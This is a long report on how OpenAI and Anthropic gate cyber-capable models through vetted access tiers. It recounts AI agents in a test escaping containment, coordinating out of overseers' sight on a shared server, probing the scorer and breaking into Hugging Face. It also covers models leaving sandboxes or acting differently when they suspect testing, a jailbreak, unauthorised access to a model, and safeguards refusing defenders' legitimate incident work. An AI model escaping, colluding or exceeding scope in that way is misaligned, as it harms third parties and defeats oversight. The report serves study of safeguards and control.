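Fixing the flaws may take longer. ETV Bharat reported that at launch OpenAI had sent 304 critical Linux findings to the maintainers with proposed patches and was still working on other fixes. CyberScoop reported that all the flaws had already been patched. If ETV Bharat is right, a Red customer with the same model could have found some of those flaws before a fix existed.

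### How far to trust the scope figures

OpenAI tests whether a model stays in scope by placing decoy systems around the assigned target and recording whether the model attacks them. It built the test after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that OpenAI gives the model a difficult or impossible task to see whether it looks for a way around it.

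In 10,000 such tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber would exploit something outside its scope about 551 times and GPT-6 Cyber about 7 times. With the instructions that OpenAI adds for deployment, GPT-6 Cyber had no recorded violations. This is a large improvement if it carries over to real work, where a single violation could mean breaking into a stranger's server.

The model's good behaviour in the test may not carry over fully. According to CyberScoop, its training included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident, so it may have learned to behave well in situations that closely resemble the test. OpenAI is also concerned that models may recognise a test and change their behaviour, so it tries to make its tests realistic. In September it added a similar warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which now states that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

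OpenAI reported that Astra never went beyond the authorised target, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so 48% of the time. But Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that independent testers saw Astra attempt simulated attacks on the maintainers of open-source software and create fake identities. Placing a decoy beside the target would not have revealed that behaviour.

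The result for Sol also suggests that these figures depend heavily on the test conditions. OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber on Sol, yet reported failure rates of about 5.5% for one and 48% for the other. The extra training may explain part of the gap, but differences between the tests could explain much of it. No test of this kind covers a customer who names a stranger's server as the authorised target.

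### A driver's licence and a severe flaw

Max Justicz runs the technology side of a robotics start-up and looks for security flaws as a hobby. He used GPT-5.6 Sol through Blue to find a flaw that could have let attackers take control of servers running Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that Justicz needed to give the model little instruction. He pointed it at code in which he had found a bug several years earlier and asked for others as bad or worse. It found the flaw in about two hours. Justicz reported it to the Debian Project, which maintains the affected software and issued a fix. Nobody is known to have exploited the flaw.

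The case is good evidence that a general model can find serious flaws in widely used software with very little direction. It is weaker evidence about vetted access. Justicz knew which code to search because he had found a bug there before, and he spent about $5,000 on subscriptions and usage to find several exploits. Nobody ran the same search on an ordinary account. OpenAI says its filters sometimes block legitimate defensive work, so the search may have needed Blue, but Sol might have found the same flaw without it.

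Justicz told Fernholz he had joined the programme by uploading a photo of his driver's licence. Someone applying today would also need a hardware key. Neither requirement would have distinguished Justicz from someone who planned to sell the flaw. If anyone had later connected an attack with his account, the record of his identity would have helped an investigator.

He also complained that OpenAI appeared to have recently "nerfed" Blue, making it less useful for finding vulnerabilities. The published rules don't show whether he was right. At the end of November, they still entitled Blue members to fewer refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model he had used. But members would have returned to standard safeguards if they moved to Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, or if they didn't notice that Daybreak now has a switch that is off by default. Either could have made Blue seem weaker. OpenAI could also have tightened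 its filters without changing the rules.

OpenAI wants to make strong models widely available because, it argues, defenders have less and less time to prepare before attackers use AI at much greater speed and scale. Its general reasons for holding back are the extra risks of models with fewer safeguards, which people could misuse and which could behave badly on their own. In May it said that wider access would require more confidence about who was using a model, which systems they were targeting and whether the work was authorised. It later said it was working to bring reduced refusals on Astra to Blue.

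These reasons connect the two halves of Justicz's account. If a photo of a licence is enough to get in, OpenAI has good reason to limit what Blue members can do with its strongest models. It has since tightened the entry requirements but has still kept the newest models out of the tier. Thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, and most of them presumably mean no harm. The limits hinder them, while attackers can use open-weight models with their refusals removed. This complaint recurs in the wider debate over access.

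OpenAI might be able to loosen Blue again for individuals if it vetted them more strictly. For example, it could ask applicants for a record of security flaws they had reported responsibly. Justicz could have supplied one, but newcomers to the field would need another way to qualify.

### Where side-channel and prompt-extraction work would fall

OpenAI mentions neither technique in its published tiers. The placements below are inferences from the kinds of work OpenAI lists for each tier, and assume the researcher has the owner's permission.

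| Work | Likely tier | Reason for the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Checking whether one's own chat service leaks topics through its traffic | Ordinary account or Blue | Ordinary accounts cover general defensive work, and most of this is data analysis |
| Reviewing one's own code for timing leaks | Ordinary account or Blue | Both list secure code review |
| Writing a Spectre demonstration to check a repair | Blue, possibly Red | Blue lists patch validation, but exploit development belongs to Red |
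| Searching a phone or processor for unknown side channels | Red | Red lists controlled vulnerability research |
| Extracting the hidden prompt of one's own assistant | Red in name, though an ordinary account may be enough | Red teaming belongs to Red, but everyday requests often work |

The Spectre case is the hardest to assign to a tier. In May, a model at the middle tier wrote an exploit for a published flaw so that a defender could test a repair, and a Spectre demonstration on an engineer's own chip has the same purpose. The model might still refuse, because each model has its own limits in addition to the tier's rules. An engineer would have to try it to find out. If she used Astra, her organisation would need Red approval in any case.

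Independent researchers who search for new side channels lose the most under these rules. They can't apply for Red, so they would have to use Blue and the older models, or persuade an eligible organisation to take them on. The loss may be modest so far, because SCAgent found dozens of signals on the iPhone with ordinary commercial models. It would grow if newer models were much better at the task and also more likely to refuse it.

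For prompt extraction, the owner's permission matters more than the tier. Daybreak members agree to a policy against compromising the confidentiality of an information system without authorisation, and extracting the hidden instructions of a shop's assistant without permission would plausibly break it. A firm testing its own assistant avoids this problem, as long as it uses the Daybreak model only to attack the assistant. If the firm ran the assistant on that model, it would be giving its customers access that OpenAI doesn't allow it to share.

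Daybreak covers only systems that members own or are explicitly authorised to test, so members at either tier would need OpenAI's separate consent to extract the hidden reasoning of its own models.

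## Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic began by holding back a model, whereas OpenAI began by loosening safeguards on models the public could already use. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model generally, because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. About 50 organisations got access through Project Glasswing. By November Anthropic was selling a successor to the public with high-risk security work blocked, and was vetting people who wanted those blocks lifted.

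### Who got Mythos Preview, and on what terms

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got the model. The Pentagon was among the participants, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Tech Brew.

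Anthropic supported its decision with examples of flaws the model had found. One was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and had gone unnoticed for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

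The maintainers had patched all of these before the announcement. For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the flaw's description. Nobody can recover the description from the hash. Once the flaw is fixed and Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had the finding in April.

Anthropic restricted the release to give defenders a head start. In June it predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. With early access, the people who maintain the most widely used software could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models.

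Partners could use the model to scan their own code and open-source code, examine compiled programs and run penetration tests. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens sent and $125 per million received. The current version costs about a third as much. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups, whose members often maintain important software without pay.

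Partners had a fairly weak duty to share findings. They were to exchange information and good practice "to the extent they're able", which left each company to decide what it could reveal. Anthropic committed to publishing a report within 90 days.

The partners' agreements also contained confidentiality terms, which Anthropic said the partners had asked for at the outset, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. In May, Anthropic loosened the terms so that partners could share findings with other companies, governments, the press and the public. The change mattered outside the programme because a flaw that a bank finds in a shared software component may also exist in thousands of other companies' products, and those companies can't fix it until somebody tells them.

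### The people who got in without approval

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that "a handful of users" outside the programme, in a private online forum, had gained access to the model on the day it was announced and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person. The group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that it had access. Its exact size is not public.

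The group gained access through a member who worked for a contractor to Anthropic, Fortune (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg. They guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic used for its other models, helped by information that hackers had earlier obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group met in a private Discord channel devoted to finding out about unreleased models, according to The Next Web.

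Bloomberg's source said that the group had not used Mythos for cybersecurity purposes. A live demonstration can't confirm that, since it shows only what the users chose to do while being watched. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic had no indication that the activity had spread further. The group could still use the model when Bloomberg published its story two weeks after the launch.

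The access reportedly came through a supplier to Anthropic, not through any of the companies Anthropic had chosen for Glasswing, so careful selection of partners would not have prevented it. A contractor's login is legitimate, so its use doesn't look like an intrusion, and an address that follows a known pattern can be guessed. Anthropic needed to check whether each account was entitled to use this particular model. Either that check was missing or the contractor's account passed it.

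This group apparently wanted to try a new model and was willing to show a reporter its access. A foreign intelligence service with the same access would have kept quiet. Anthropic could have learned of such a user only from its own records or its vendor's, and it is unclear whether anyone had used them to identify this group before Bloomberg reported on it.

Anthropic later ran cybersecurity tests with an evaluation partner in an environment that was mistakenly left connected to the internet, and Claude reached real systems while looking for the answer to an exercise. Anthropic said that neither company knew about the mistake until later monitoring found it, and that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped. Nobody stole access in this case, but Anthropic's control over its model again depended on how well another company had set up its computers. Every new partner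 or contractor adds more systems that Anthropic doesn't run.

### One model sold as two

Anthropic widened the programme on 2 June, adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Many were in sectors that previously had few members, such as power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had also received access.

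A week later Anthropic put the same abilities on general sale for the first time, with Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for approved users. It has kept this split since. Anthropic released version 5.2 of both on 9 November, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026).

| Product | Who can use it | What happens to a high-risk cyber request |
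|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | Any paying customer | The older Opus 4.8 usually answers instead |
| Mythos 5.2 | People and organisations approved for security or biology research | For security users, it depends on their level of approval |
| Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2 | Companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan | The user can't send one, and receives only a list of flaws and suggested fixes |

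In early testing, the classifiers on Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than those on Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The drop could mean that the classifiers raise fewer false alarms or that they miss more attacks. By Anthropic's own assessment, the safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean fewer false alarms.

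Claude Security gives defenders some of Mythos's capabilities without letting them direct the model. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can steer the model towards an attack. Claude Security users choose a codebase and get back a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested fix, but they cannot ask for an exploit. Anthropic is also working with security companies that want to build Mythos into their own products in this way.

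This seems a sensible compromise for companies that mainly want to repair their software. It doesn't remove the dual-use problem, since a list of flaws is useful to an attacker too. Anthropic says the product is for code that the customer owns, but many companies run the same open-source software, and anyone can copy that software into a repository. An attacker who found flaws this way would still have to write the exploit with another tool.

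### Why Fable 5 was suspended after three days

On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. At 5:21 that afternoon, it had received an export control directive from the US government to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company said it could be sure of complying only by disabling both models for everyone.

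The government's letter cited national security without giving details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic believed the reason was a *jailbreak*, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block. The company said the method amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and that it had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

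Anthropic's main objection was that the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new, because other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. This argument from marginal uplift is a good one if Anthropic has described the evidence correctly. The government did not include its own account in the letter and gave Anthropic only verbal evidence, so outsiders have only the account of Anthropic, which lost its product.

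The company also distinguished a narrow jailbreak, which works in specific circumstances, from a universal one, which unlocks a wide range of attacks. Testers inside and outside Anthropic, including the US government and the UK AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards before launch. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would. It therefore tried to make jailbreaks narrow or hard to find, and used the customer data it stores to detect successful ones. The company argued that no developer could release a model if a single narrow jailbreak were enough to recall it.

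The reported request was dual use, since a successful repair also shows where unpatched copies are weak. But Anthropic's generally available models are meant to find and fix flaws for defenders.

Mythos 5 had no comparable safeguards to bypass, yet its approved users also lost access. For a hospital or electricity company in the middle of a security review, this had the same effect as an outage. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that the company later restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations with the government's approval. Anthropic also restored Fable 5 to the public. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that AI companies would need to consider whether to check their users' nationality. Until then, vetting had mostly concerned applicants' identity and the purpose of their work.

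### The Cyber Verification Program

Until October, Anthropic ran two schemes. Glasswing gave invited organisations access to Mythos. Security professionals could apply to the Cyber Verification Program for fewer blocks on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October, Anthropic merged the two schemes into one programme with three tiers, all of which include Mythos.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
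|---|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, checking whether a flaw is real | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government |
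| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews now take longer | None |

Ordinary accounts are still enough for reviewing code, fixing known problems and sorting security alerts.

Individuals applying for Defense Access must verify their identity and describe their security work. When the tiers opened, Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reported that Anthropic was looking for individual researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities, though the published instructions don't list this as a requirement. Accepted individuals can use Mythos 5.2, the newest version. OpenAI's lower tier, by contrast, keeps standard safeguards on OpenAI's newest models.

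A testing firm can be considered for Red Team Access if it has an accreditation or one recent credit in its own name for a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A smaller firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted report or client reference from the past year. A company's internal team must provide proof of a wider security programme and of its testers' qualifications.

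An independent researcher can't apply, even with 20 CVE credits, though a company with one credit can. Anthropic may have good reason for this, since it also asks organisations in this tier to confirm that they use background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. A person working alone could hardly meet the first of these requirements. But the requirements concern who could steal or misuse the access, and meeting them is little evidence that a researcher is competent or honest.

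The programme also limits how approved organisations use their access. Only members of the team named in the application may use the upper two tiers, and if an organisation exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose access until it removes someone. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access will stop accepting long-lived API keys. A security firm approved to serve customers may give them finished work that its staff have reviewed, or a defensive product that doesn't let them query the model directly. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products in which customers write their own prompts.

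### What stays blocked, and who can appeal

Anthropic forbids some activity in every tier, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system with traffic until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also forbids any request in which the user states a malicious purpose. Approved users may still have permitted work refused or blocked, because the classifiers make mistakes.

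Approval changes only the cyber safeguards. A security team gets no extra help with biology, and probably none with extracting Claude's hidden reasoning, which Anthropic protects under separate rules on distillation. For side-channel research, checking a reported timing leak fits Defense Access, but a researcher who wants to write a new Spectre exploit would probably need Red Team Access, which is available only through an organisation.

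Anthropic tested the tiers by asking Opus 5.5 to carry out simulated multi-stage cyber operations. The test had ten challenges, with five attempts at each.

| Level of access | Attempts blocked at some point, of 50 | Attempts completed, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

The middle row is roughly what Anthropic wanted, since a defender analysing malware does not need to carry out a whole attack. However, the test included no ordinary defensive work, so it doesn't show how often the classifiers will interrupt a hospital's security team, for example. Four of the 50 attacks also still succeeded, and this tier is open to individuals.

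ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the model succeeded 67.6% of the time with no safeguards. With Red Team Access, it succeeded 68% of the time. The classifiers therefore did not hold back an approved red team on attacks like these, and Anthropic was relying on its vetting, its monitoring and the customer's own controls. The classifiers would still matter if a member asked for something forbidden in every tier, but the published results don't cover such requests.

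Applicants whom Anthropic wrongly rejects have fewer formal options than before. In the summer version of the rules, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, Anthropic said it expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake and offered a form for reports and appeals. Under the rules in force since October, Anthropic directs applicants to reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence, but does not promise a second reviewer or an explanation of what was wrong. Applicants rejected for the upper tiers keep any lower tier they qualified for.

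For an applicant who sent the wrong document, reapplying is probably quicker than appealing. Reapplying is less useful to someone who believes the company misread her work, because she may have nothing new to add.

### How much better Mythos is

Most of the figures on Mythos come from Anthropic. Its main test of finding flaws counts how many of 1,829 vulnerabilities, all already published by other people, the model finds again. Anthropic tested the access tiers with CyScenarioBench, its separate test of multi-stage attacks.

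| Model | Known flaws found again | Multi-stage attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.3% | 61.7% |
| Opus 5.5 without safeguards | 81.3% | 67.6% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 89.6% | 76.3% |

Opus, the model family Anthropic recommends for everyday work, beat Mythos 5.1 on both tests with its safeguards off. Mythos 5.2 is roughly level with Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's other cyber evaluations, according to an Anthropic footnote reported by Mediasat. In April, a separate, secret model had abilities that Anthropic's public models lacked. By autumn, the public models had much the same abilities and differed mainly in their safeguards. The tiers in the Cyber Verification Program therefore matter more now than which model a researcher uses.

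The scores may also overstate how well the models do on unknown flaws, because a published vulnerability or its patch can appear in a model's training data. The results don't show how much a model might have remembered.

Mozilla has more direct experience from searching its Firefox browser for bugs. Its engineer Brian Grinstead told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 in successive searches, although each earlier round had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. His comment appeared in Anthropic's launch material and includes no underlying numbers, but Mozilla knows the code well enough to tell a real bug from a false one.

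Another result comes closer to measuring marginal uplift. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that, of the confirmed bugs Mythos found, one in six had been missed by every other leading model the firm tried. At least one other model had found each of the rest, so a defender or an attacker without Mythos could have found most of these bugs by running several models. The remaining sixth might still include the most dangerous bugs, since a bug that other tools miss is less likely to have been fixed.

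Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were rated critical or high severity. The figures come from 33 reports by some of the partners, who classified their findings in different ways. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

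These numbers are strong evidence that the programme was useful. But nobody searched the same code with an ordinary model, so it is unclear how many of the flaws only Mythos could have found. Anthropic said in June that checking, reporting and patching flaws had become the bottleneck, rather than finding them. Until a flaw is patched, anyone else who discovers it may be able to exploit it.

### Cryptography, and staying inside the sandbox

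Researchers can also use a model of this kind to look for weaknesses in cryptography. In July 2026, such work produced results against HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and against a shortened version of AES, the standard cipher that protects much of the world's data. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to learn how much safety margin the full cipher has. Each result cost about $100,000, and neither affected any system in use. Most independent researchers could not afford that even if Anthropic approved them. An attacker would gain little from either result, but the designers of a signature scheme benefit from learning about a weakness before anyone adopts the scheme.

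Long projects like these leave a model working alone for hours, so its users need to know whether it will stay within the limits they set. Anthropic tested this in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model. Most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

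The improvement is large, but the newest models also said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict, and it also relies on monitoring and outside testers. The UK AI Security Institute and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the 5.2 model before its release. A red team with Red Team Access would be wise to block the model's route to other systems rather than rely on the 3.1% figure.

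### Choosing who gets to defend

The selection of partners drew criticism because access to these models has commercial value. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued in June that AI companies were becoming a new centre of power in the industry, since they help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Security companies, which used to compete on staff, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models.

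The first partners included CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, which all sell security products. Smaller competitors outside the programme couldn't offer their customers the same vulnerability searches, however good their engineers were. Those customers stayed less well protected and had no say in which firms joined.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains how the company chose its partners, which answers part of the criticism. It looked for organisations whose code many others depend on, and estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. By that standard, it makes sense to start with the makers of operating systems and cloud services, because one repair protects everyone who uses them. The standard works less well for firms that sell security services, because their value depends on how many clients they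 protect and the largest firms already have the most.

Anthropic also accepted that the programme was far too small. It wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but it had admitted only about 200 organisations by then. In April it had suggested that an independent body with members from companies and the public sector might eventually be better suited to run such projects. That would answer the objection about power more fully than adding partners would, because a company with products to sell would no longer decide who gets access.

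The October programme partly addressed the criticism. It replaced invitations with published requirements, so a small firm can now see what evidence it needs and apply. Anthropic still makes each decision, with the US government involved at the top tier. The original partners also kept an advantage. Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access without a new review for the models they already used, while a newcomer has to prove that it is authorised to test critical systems and explain what it can't do with Red Team Access.

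## The Hugging Face break-in and the investigators who were refused

OpenAI and Anthropic decide who gets their less restricted models mainly by checking the people and companies that apply. A break-in in July 2026 showed that a trusted user can cause harm with such a model, and that lacking one can hamper a defender. OpenAI was testing AI agents with reduced safeguards when hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face then tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked much of the work.

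### A test without the usual safeguards

The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits and which OpenAI later used to score GPT-6 Cyber. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI ran the agents' test without the classifiers that block high-risk cyber requests from customers, according to the technical report it published on 26 August. It also left out the automatic review of risky actions and the standing instructions it gives its public coding agent to stay within bounds.

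A research prototype about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release it. Other agents ran on a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine how the agents had behaved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared server. By 13 July these agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

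The agents reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in the shared server. They combined login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. Less than 13 hours after first running code on one machine there, they had administrator access across several groups of machines. They downloaded four private code repositories. They also opened five datasets of solutions to security tests, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any public model or dataset.

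### Why the agents attacked a stranger

Some of the test's 898 tasks were probably impossible. There are 198 that no model has ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent stuck on one of them tended to look for another way to pass, and the longer OpenAI let it work, the more likely it was to start probing its environment. Training had encouraged this behavior. OpenAI found earlier cases in which an agent got round a broken or missing tool by breaking into part of its environment, and received a reward for completing the task.

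OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers the test required. They did not submit these answers, because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

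Many agents wrote in their private reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined it anyway. At least one declined because it judged the activity malicious. The agents showed some caution about causing damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, noticed that every destructive command the agents sent to the company's cloud services used a setting that only simulates the result. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Copying private data without permission is still a break-in, even if nothing is deleted.

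The outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the researchers delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, so their counts are estimates. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information. The researchers say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions unless noted in the text. They did not investigate OpenAI's response to the attack, for which the main source is OpenAI itself.

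### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI had cut the agents off from the internet but had given them a server that supplied software packages. Many agents used the same login for this server, which let them see traces of each other's work and leave messages. The server also had an outside connection that the agents could exploit.

Staff and monitoring tools noticed parts of this well before the break-in.

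| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Its report describes no immediate response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected scanning of the internal network, which responders traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | The server had failed under heavy use, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | Took it offline, rebuilt it, blocked the known flaw and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
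| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual activity linked to the server | Began stopping the test, and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents were back on the internet by 8 July, a day after the tests resumed. OpenAI had fixed the flaw it knew about, but the leaders in charge of handling incidents did not yet understand how important the message board was. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible.

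Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The July repair is the clearest example. Closing the hole was a weaker response than stopping the tests until someone had explained the behaviour, because an agent that has already taken over one server will probably look for another way out.

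OpenAI says the monitoring it now runs on agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In preliminary tests, the instructions and software around its public coding agent reduced attempts to compromise outside systems more than 100-fold, and automatic review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. These results suggest that the missing safeguards mattered a great deal. But OpenAI ran these checks after the break-in, when it already knew what behaviour to look for, and a new kind of misbehaviour might be harder to detect.

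Vetted researchers' access falls somewhere between that of OpenAI's testers and that of ordinary customers. GPT-5.6 Sol still refused nearly all advanced requests from Daybreak Blue members, so it was more restricted than the version in the July test. Red members using GPT-5.6-Cyber met far fewer refusals. If they used it in OpenAI's coding agent, the agent's standing instructions would still apply, as would automatic review if they switched it on. If they connected the model to their own agent, with a short prompt and no reviewer, the set-up would be much more like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

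### What the investigators could not get help with

Hugging Face detected the attack partly by using language models to sort its security alerts. The team then wanted AI agents to analyze its records of more than 17,000 events, reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from false trails.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the team first tried leading models through their commercial interfaces. The team had to send them many real attack commands and pieces of exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The disclosure did not name the models, but a longer account on 27 July identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work", as Forlini reports. That wording implies that the models did some of it. Hugging Face did not say how many requests the models refused.

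Models refused none of the requests about reading logs in the student competition described earlier. Hugging Face's logs were probably harder to get past the safeguards because they were full of working attack code. If the classifiers running in mid-July checked files as well as messages, as those on Anthropic's newer Opus models do, the logs alone could have caused a block, no matter how carefully the team explained its purpose.

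The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai), and ran it on its own machines. The intruder had split up, compressed and encrypted much of its traffic. GLM-5.2 helped decode most of these messages, according to the Hugging Face account reprinted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

The decoding mattered because a company must know which credentials an intruder has taken in order to cancel them. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the team eventually recovered, noze reports. A company that stopped there could have left the intruder with working passwords while believing it had cancelled them all. (Hugging Face also replaced many credentials as a precaution, which reduces this risk but causes more disruption.)

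Running the model locally had another advantage. The logs contained live credentials, and Hugging Face did not have to send them to another company.

Hugging Face's disclosure does not state how long the refusals delayed the investigation. It reports that the AI analysis took hours, when such work would usually take days. The intruder's last recorded action was on 13 July, after the security team had cut the intruder's network access. Since the analysis covered the full log, much of it must have taken place after the attack ended. The refusals made the investigation harder, but there is no good evidence that they allowed the agents to stay longer or take more.

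The slow detection had another cause. Several security systems had picked up signs of the intruder, but nothing combined those signs into an alert serious enough to bring in a person quickly. A more permissive model would have helped with detection only if Hugging Face had already connected it to those systems.

### How often safeguards hinder defenders

Randolph Barr, head of security at the software company Cequence Security, told SecureWorld (*When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*) that the attacker's agent had worked without restrictions while safeguards blocked the victim's investigation. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, also blamed classifiers that can't tell an investigator from an attacker.

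In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defender in the middle of an attack needs tools that won't refuse to examine malicious code and a provider that won't flag her account. His point about accounts is a good one, because a suspension for suspicious activity could also cut off the investigator's other AI tools. But Delangue's business depends on open models, so he has an interest in concluding that defenders should use them.

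In July, David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, cited the Hugging Face case as a reason not to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform. The US government had made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 over a jailbreak a month earlier, so within about a month Anthropic had faced complaints that its safeguards were too weak and that they were too strong. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

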